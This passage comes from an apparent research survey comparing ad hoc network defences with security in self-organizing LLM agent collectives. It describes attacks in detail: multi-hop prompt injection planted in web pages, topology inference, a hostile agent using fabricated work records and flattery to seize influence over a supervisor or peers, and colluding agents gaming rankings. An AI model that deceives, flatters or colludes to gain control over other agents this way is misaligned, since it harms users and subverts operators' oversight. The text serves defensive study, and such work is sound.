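**Keys were hard to manage.** In a network of 400 routers with one shared key, excluding one router means changing the key on the other 399, many of them in private homes. Individual keys avoid this, but somebody still has to issue and revoke them. In an IETF e-mail exchange about OLSRv2, *secdir re-review of draft-ietf-manet-olsrv2-16* (2012), one participant expected operators to distribute keys separately, typically in advance, and remarked that "something has to be done before deployment" whatever the method. Needing this setup defeats much of the purpose of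 a self-organizing network.

False accusations are a plausible reason to avoid watchdogs in particular. Clausen and colleagues describe a common mistake in which someone sets up a Linux computer as a router but forgets to turn on packet forwarding, making it an accidental black hole. A watchdog would correctly route traffic around it, but a system that punished its owner would drive away a volunteer who only needed advice. A rooftop router may also be the only connection to the houses behind it, so wrongly excluding it could cut them off.

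**Overhead** seems the weakest explanation. Signatures were slow on the handheld computers of 2003, but by 2018 a 10-euro router could handle them. The watchdog didn't reduce performance on the four laptops. In Marti and colleagues' simulations, most of the extra traffic came from searching for new routes after an accusation, so accusing too many nodes caused part of the overhead.

This ranking is a judgement based on indirect evidence. Conti's articles explain why MANETs failed to spread, but not why operators rejected a particular defence. A survey of operators would test the ranking better.

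### Do the same obstacles apply to AI agents?

Ad hoc network defences went unused partly because there were few networks to protect, but large groups of agents already exist, such as those on Microsoft's internal platform and those that attacked Hugging Face. Each of these groups used one company's agents or ran on one company's platform. If most groups stay that way, their operators can keep a list of members, as the owners of sensor networks do, and defences designed for strangers may again go unused. Those defences will matter more if agents from many companies start to hire one another.

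Keys should be easier to manage for agents than for radios. An agent's server is normally online, so its operator can replace a key or check whether someone else's is still valid without first finding a safe route through the network. The web already has a system for issuing certificates to servers, but those certificates don't establish which agents should be allowed to join a collective. A key shared by all agents would have the same weakness as in OLSRv2, because one misled agent could expose everybody.

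Calculating a signature takes almost no computation compared with running a language model, but reviewing another agent's work, as in MeshHeal, usually means running a model again. A radio watchdog only has to compare two copies of a packet, so overhead is a stronger argument against monitoring agents than it was against monitoring radios.

False accusations remain an obstacle, and probably a larger one. A silent radio may have moved out of range, and an agent that delivers poor work may have received a vague request, lacked access to a file or made a mistake. Xu and colleagues saw many tasks go unfinished with G-Safeguard, and an operator who got the same result would have good reason to switch the detector off.

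## What changes when agents choose their own connections?

Links in an ad hoc network change because devices move or switch off, whereas links in a self-organizing collective change because an agent or a program judges a connection useful. An attacker has little influence over where honest people carry their radios but may be able to influence that judgement.

### Three ways to rewire a collective

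**Pruning** starts with too many links and removes those that contribute little. GPTSwarm is an early system that works this way.

1. Every possible link between two agents gets a number, which sets the probability that the link exists.
2. The system draws a network at random using these probabilities, and the agents attempt a practice task with a known answer.
3. If the team does well, the system raises the numbers of the links in that network. If it does badly, the system lowers them.
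4. After many tasks, the system keeps the links with high numbers.

AgentPrune removes redundant links to save tokens, according to *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026). AgentDropout instead learns which agents should take part in each round.

Some systems **generate a topology for each task** instead of using one network for everything. G-Designer, described in the survey *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era* (2026), predicts links from the task and profiles of the agents and their tools. In *GoAgent* (2026), an LLM suggests groups of agents that belong together, and a trained model then selects groups for the task one at a time and connects them. GoAgent achieved the best accuracy in its comparison on six benchmarks and used fewer tokens.

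**Letting agents select partners** gives them the most direct control over their connections. In *Agent Q-Mix* (2026), agents train together, but each then decides alone how to communicate. In *Learning Who Talks to Whom* (2026), an agent can work alone, write to everyone, or write only to the partners that score above its own average.

Lu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *DyTopo*, base the choice on what agents write about themselves.

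1. A manager agent sets a goal for the round.
2. Each agent does its work and writes two short descriptions, one of what it needs and one of what it can offer.
3. For every pair, the system uses an embedding model to calculate how similar one agent's need is to the other's offer, on a scale from −1 to 1.
4. If the similarity exceeds a threshold, the agent making the offer sends its private message to the agent with the need. An agent that receives several messages reads the best match first.
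5. The manager reads a public summary from each agent. It then ends the work or sets a new goal, and the agents write new descriptions.

A programming agent might need the specifications in one round and test cases in the next, so it would receive messages from different agents each time.

DyTopo had the highest accuracy in all 16 combinations of four models and four sets of programming and mathematics problems. On average, it led the best competing method by 6.1 percentage points and agents with random links by about ten points, so the matching helped beyond letting agents talk. Some of the leads are small, however. Each mathematics set had 70 problems, so a lead of 1.4 points on one of them amounts to a single problem.

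Accuracy also depended on the threshold. On the harder mathematics problems, it was 53% at a threshold of 0.4, 43% at 0.1, where agents received too many irrelevant messages, and 39% at 0.9, where they received too few messages.

Lu and colleagues warn that misleading descriptions can cause messages to go to the wrong agents. The matching step compares only the current descriptions and does not check whether an agent's earlier offers were true. An agent that words its offer to match everyone's needs could therefore reach the whole team, and each recipient would read its message first.

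### One stubborn agent

How much an attacker gains from extra links depends on how strongly agents influence one another. Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, measured this with the Friedkin–Johnsen model, which sociologists developed to describe how people in a group change their opinions. An agent's opinion is the probability it assigns to each possible answer. After each round, agent i's new opinion is

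bᵢ(t+1) = γᵢ·sᵢ + (1 − γᵢ)·αᵢ·bᵢ(t) + (1 − γᵢ)·(1 − αᵢ)·Σⱼ wᵢⱼ·bⱼ(t).

Here sᵢ is the agent's opinion before any discussion, bᵢ(t) is its current opinion, and the sum is the average opinion of its neighbours, weighted by its attention to each (wᵢⱼ). The weights add up to 1. The number γ measures attachment to the first opinion, and α measures reluctance to change the current one.

Suppose an agent with γ = 1/3 and α = 1/2 gives the correct answer a probability of 90%, while its neighbours give it 30% on average. The three terms are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1, which add up to 0.7, so the agent's confidence falls to 70% after one round.

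If honest agents have no lasting attachment to their first opinions (γ = 0), a single agent that never changes its mind eventually brings everyone connected to it round to its own view. It needs neither good arguments nor a good reputation, since even a small pull in every round adds up. With some attachment, the group settles on a mixture of everyone's first opinions, and the attacker's share of that mixture depends on its position. For six agents with the values above and equal attention to all neighbours, the study's formulas give these shares:

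| Attacker's position | Share of the group's final opinion |
|---|---|
| At the edge of a star-shaped network | 23% |
| In a network where everybody is connected | 31% |
| At the centre of a star | 58% |

Adding more honest agents reduces the first two shares towards zero. But the share at the centre never falls below 50%, because the other agents hear only the central agent.

The agents discussed multiple-choice questions in ordinary language for ten rounds and reported their probabilities. They didn't use the formula themselves; Abedini and colleagues fitted it afterwards. It explained between 85% and 98% of the variation in opinions, depending on the model and the type of question. When they fitted it to rounds 0 to 7 only, it still explained 77% to 97% of the variation in the last three rounds.

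The main experiments used six agents, one of which was told to defend a randomly chosen wrong answer. The questions tested common sense or the choice of the right software tool. On questions that all the honest agents answered correctly without an attacker, an attack counted as successful if an honest agent switched from the right answer to a wrong one. Averaged over six language models, the success rate was 65% with the attacker at the centre of a star, 33% in a fully connected network and 24% with the attacker at the edge of a star, which is the order the formulas predict.

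A sparse network is sometimes safer than a fully connected one. *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era* summarises tests by another project, NetSafe, in which chains of agents withstood a single attacker better on factual and common-sense questions, while fully connected networks did better on mathematics.

### Trust scores for the speakers

Abedini and colleagues also tested a defence that makes agents less attentive to unreliable peers. The system's owner scores each agent on questions with known answers, attaches the score to the agent's messages, and tells recipients to follow the most trusted agents rather than the majority.

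In one version, an agent's score is the square of the share of ten warm-up questions it answers correctly, and it then stays fixed. An agent with eight correct answers gets 0.64. In another version, every agent starts at 0.5 and the owner updates the scores on a random 20% of the real questions. A third version combines the two. The table shows how often the attack succeeded.

| Attacker | Trust scores | Ministral-3 14B | Qwen3 235B | GPT-5 mini | GPT-OSS 120B | MiniMax M2.5 |
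|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives wrong answers | None | 49% | 22% | 19% | 9% | 10% |
| Always gives wrong answers | Random updates | 35% | 5% | 2% | 2% | 16% |
| Always gives wrong answers | Warm-up, then fixed | 21% | 3% | 2% | 2% | 5% |
| Answers the warm-up correctly | Warm-up, then fixed | 78% | 61% | 83% | 95% | 46% |
| Answers the warm-up correctly | Warm-up and random updates | 36% | 8% | 35% | 15% | 17% |

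When an attacker behaved well during the warm-up, fixed scores were worse than having no defence. GPT-OSS agents resisted 91% of attacks when using their own judgement, but only 5% once their instructions told them to trust the attacker. Random updates repaired much of the damage, but three of the five models still did worse than without any scores. Random updates alone made MiniMax agents slightly more vulnerable.

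The warm-up test is a worst case because the attacker knew which questions counted towards its score. But the defence needs a central owner with a supply of known answers, which an open collective of strangers would not have.

### Attacks that follow the links

An attacker outside the collective can also exploit its topology. *Don't Trust Your Upstream* (Liang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who can send questions to a multi-agent system and plant material where its agents will read it, but who has no access to the agents or their messages. Agents that can run commands or delete files rarely read outside material directly, so the attacker has to reach them through other agents.

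1. The attacker asks questions that look harmless and works out from the answers which agents exist and who writes to whom.
2. It chooses a route from an agent that reads outside material to one with dangerous powers.
3. It plants instructions on a web page or in a file, worded so that each agent on the route treats them as part of its normal job and passes them on.

The reconstructed topologies were accurate, with an average F1 score of 0.94. Across three agent frameworks, five topologies and three language models, the whole attack succeeded in 40% to 78% of attempts. It succeeded in 85% of attempts on two existing applications, one for research and one for share trading. Two older attacks designed for single agents never caused a harmful action in the same three frameworks.

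For harmful goals, the average success rate was about 61% in star-shaped networks and 48% in meshes. The likely reason, as in the opinion experiments, is that an instruction can reach any other agent in one more step once it gets through the centre of a star.

Liang and colleagues also built a prototype defence. It compares what an exposed agent saw with what that agent reported, lowers trust in agents near a mismatch, and stops less trusted agents from taking risky actions. It blocked 94.8% of these attacks in preliminary tests.

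### Inferring and hiding a topology

Asking agents who they work with is conspicuous, and a keyword filter can stop it. *Web Weaver* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that avoids such questions. The attacker controls one ordinary agent and has records of conversations from a similar collective of its own. It uses these records to train a program to recognise which agent wrote a message from the message's content and style. Applying the program to the messages its agent receives reveals that agent's neighbours. To find links further away, the attacker tries to get the neighbours to pass on their own conversations. If they refuse, a second program estimates the missing links from patterns in known networks.

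The method was about 60% more accurate than earlier ones when defences were active. The attacker must know which agents take part and have suitable records, which is realistic for a partner in a joint project but less so for a stranger.

*Illusion* (Cheung, Guo and colleagues, 2026) hides the real links among false ones. It writes messages for the false links in the style of the supposed sender. It first tests how much each false link's messages change the recipient's answers, then adds the least disruptive links one at a time until the team's results begin to change.

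The best method for inferring links had an F1 score above 0.87 without the false links and 0.62 with them, so an attacker using it would still learn a good deal. The false links lowered GPT-5.4's score from above 0.62 to below 0.38. All the collectives tested ran on small open models. The false messages also use extra tokens every time the agents work.

Some researchers prefer not to rely on keeping the topology secret. *MESA* (2026), which helps operators decide which links to protect first, assumes the attacker already knows all of it.

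Rewiring could hide connections better than false links do, because a map of one task's connections may be wrong for the next. But it would also make *Illusion* harder to use, since the operator would have to test new false links after every change. Liang and colleagues designed their route planning to cope with changing links but tested it only on fixed topologies, so it is unknown how much rewiring protects against such attacks.

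### Can an attacker steer the rewiring?

The attackers in these studies use links that others have chosen. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* explicitly assumes that the attacker cannot add or cut links. *MESA* and *Concealing LLM-Based Multi-Agent Topology via Phantom Structure Injection* (2026), another proposal for hiding a topology, make the same assumption. Yet Abedini and colleagues list manipulating the topology as one of four ways to take over a group's opinion.

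*The Show-Up Attack* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test of such manipulation. In the test, a supervisor assigns tasks to nine agents with different jobs, such as messages, payments and web searches. One hostile agent tries to get involved in tasks outside its job, for example to see private information, by persuading the supervisor that its role has grown. The attack succeeds if the supervisor later consults that agent about another agent's task or lets it direct the work.

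A single attempt by a small attacker model, without help from other agents, succeeded on 32% to 73% of later tasks, depending on the supervisor's model. GPT-5.6-Sol was the most vulnerable. The user would rarely notice, because the tasks still got done. With Gemini-3.6-Flash as supervisor, for instance, the share of completed tasks fell by only three percentage points.

Fabricated evidence usually worked better than a bare claim. When all agents ran on Gemini-3.6-Flash, the hostile agent succeeded on 16% of tasks by claiming a larger role, 99% by using false records of past work, and 97% by misleading honest agents into recommending it. Pressure was much less effective than persuasion, succeeding on 19% of tasks when colluding agents refused to work except through the hostile one.

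Repeated attempts helped the attacker. With Kimi-K3, success on bare claims rose from about 20% after one attempt to nearly 90% after nine. In one run of 100 tasks with Qwen3.8-Flash, the last attempt came at task 63, but the attacker's participation kept rising until about task 80, when it reached 67% of recent tasks. The supervisor had saved the false claims in its memory. The attacker's share then fell as ordinary work accumulated, but not to zero.

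Defences gave uneven protection. A warning not to accept other agents' claims of authority reduced GPT-5.6-Sol's rate from 83% to 26% for bare claims, but hardly helped when the attacker pretended that new tasks were part of its old one. Routing all assignments through the supervisor stopped the attacker from directing other agents' work in the tests with misled recommenders, but the supervisor still asked for the attacker's advice in more than 85% of cases.

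Zhang and colleagues noticed that successful attacks added an average of 4.4 tool calls per task, compared with 0.6 for failed ones. An operator might treat extra tool calls as a warning sign, although nobody has yet tested how reliable that sign is.

A ranking can also influence which agents connect. *Internet 3.0* (2025) simulated agents that choose whom to call from a ranking recalculated after each period. A group of five to ten colluding agents called one another to appear popular. Of the four ranking methods in the simulation, the one based only on usage gave the group the most weight. False descriptions can have a similar effect when agents choose from a directory, as *We Have All the Cards* (2026) describes for the A2A protocol.

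*The Show-Up Attack* uses a supervisor to choose agents' partners, and *Internet 3.0* uses a formula. Neither study tests a hostile agent among LLM agents that pick their own partners. The danger in that case is still an inference, but a fairly direct one, because agents that believe false claims about a colleague's role would probably also believe them when choosing partners.

### A flattering agent gains links

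An invented example shows how such steering could work. Five honest agents, A to E, and a hostile one, M, work together for several rounds. Each honest agent scores the others for usefulness and listens to those that score above the average score it gives, a rule based on the one in *Learning Who Talks to Whom*. Each gives two of the other honest agents 0.6 and the remaining two 0.5.

M starts with a score of 0.5 from A, 0.4 from B, 0.3 from C, 0.2 from D and 0.1 from E. Its public summaries praise everyone's work and repeat what they want to hear, so each of the five raises M's score by 0.1 per round, up to 1.

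After round 1, A's score for M is 0.6. This is above A's average of (0.6 + 0.6 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.6)/5 = 0.56, so A begins to listen to M. After round 3, A's score for M is 0.8, which raises the average to exactly 0.6. The two honest colleagues with 0.6 are no longer above average, so A stops listening to them, although their work is as good as before.

| After round | Agents that listen to M | Agents that listen only to M |
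|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | None |
| 2 | A, B | None |
| 3 | A, B, C | A |
| 4 | A, B, C, D | A, B |
| 5 | All five | A, B, C |
| 6 | All five | A, B, C, D |
| 7 | All five | All five |

M is now at the centre of a star that it didn't have to build. If M never changes its opinion and the honest agents keep the same γ and α, M's share of the group's final opinion rises from 17%, when no other agent listened to it, to 58%.

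A fixed threshold, as in DyTopo, limits the damage much better than an average that the attacker can raise. If agents listened to everyone who scored above 0.55, M would still gain all five listeners, but each listener would keep its two honest partners, and M's share would be 38%.

The example assumes that agents reward flattery. If they scored M only on results they could check, M would gain nothing by praising them. But a collective needs judgement most on tasks whose results agents can't check, and on those tasks a reviewer that often corrects others could lose links while M gains them.

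### Cutting off a bad agent, and losing its record

Rewiring can also work against an attacker. *Active Learning for Communication Structure Optimization in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) planted fake agents in an initially fully connected team that answered general-knowledge questions. In the paper's example, after a short period of training, the normal agents no longer read anything from the fake ones, while the useful agents stayed connected. GPTSwarm's optimisation also recovered some of the accuracy lost to hostile agents.

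An optimiser like this removes a link because the team does better without it, so it needs no model of the attack and no test for whether an agent is malicious or merely incompetent. But it can learn to remove the link only if the agent misbehaves during training. An agent that behaved well until training ended would keep its links, much as Abedini and colleagues' attacker kept its trust score.

Frequent rewiring can also stop agents from building up the history that monitoring depends on. Suppose 50 agents each work with five partners per round, and an agent needs 20 observations of another to judge it, roughly the number of dropped packets after which OCEAN lists a neighbour as faulty. If each meeting gives one observation, judging a fixed partner takes 20 rounds. If partners change at random every round, two particular agents meet only about once in ten rounds, so it takes nearly 200.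 A hostile agent could cheat each partner once and move on without any of them seeing enough to recognise a pattern.

If the partners pooled their observations, they would have 20 after only four rounds, but with the usual risk of false reports. A platform with a complete log doesn't need these reports, and it keeps its record of an agent when the links change. DyTopo saves the network from each round, so its operator can look up who received whose messages. In a collective spread over several companies, an agent's record would be split up whenever the agent changed partners.

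Failures are also harder to diagnose when agents change their links. If a team's results improve after a rewiring, the operator may not know whether a bad agent is gone or the new partners work better together. ODSBR's link weights would also be less useful for finding the cause, because a link that exists for only one task is never penalized a second time.

### Does movement help security?

Researchers on ad hoc networks had a similar disagreement about movement. It breaks routes and, as the watchdog simulations showed, causes false accusations. But Čapkun, Hubaux and Buttyán argued in *Mobility Helps Security in Ad Hoc Networks* (2003) that it also helps security by bringing people together. When two people meet, they can see each other and exchange keys over a very short-range connection, such as infrared, that nobody far away can interfere with. As people move around, they meet more of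 the other members, so a network can build up secure relationships without a central authority being online.

This argument applies only partly to agents. Two people who meet can see whom they are dealing with, but two newly linked agents know only that something matched them, perhaps based on a false description. An attacker also has to travel to meet people, but can contact thousands of agents at once.

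The other part of the benefit comes from meeting people one would not have chosen, and a collective could imitate that. Besides its preferred partners, each agent could listen to one colleague that the platform assigns at random. In the flattery example, each honest agent would then have heard one honest colleague as well as M in the last round. If each had given both equal attention, M's share would have been 44% instead of 58%. Some conversations would be less useful, and the platform would have to make the assignments itself so that M could not influence them.
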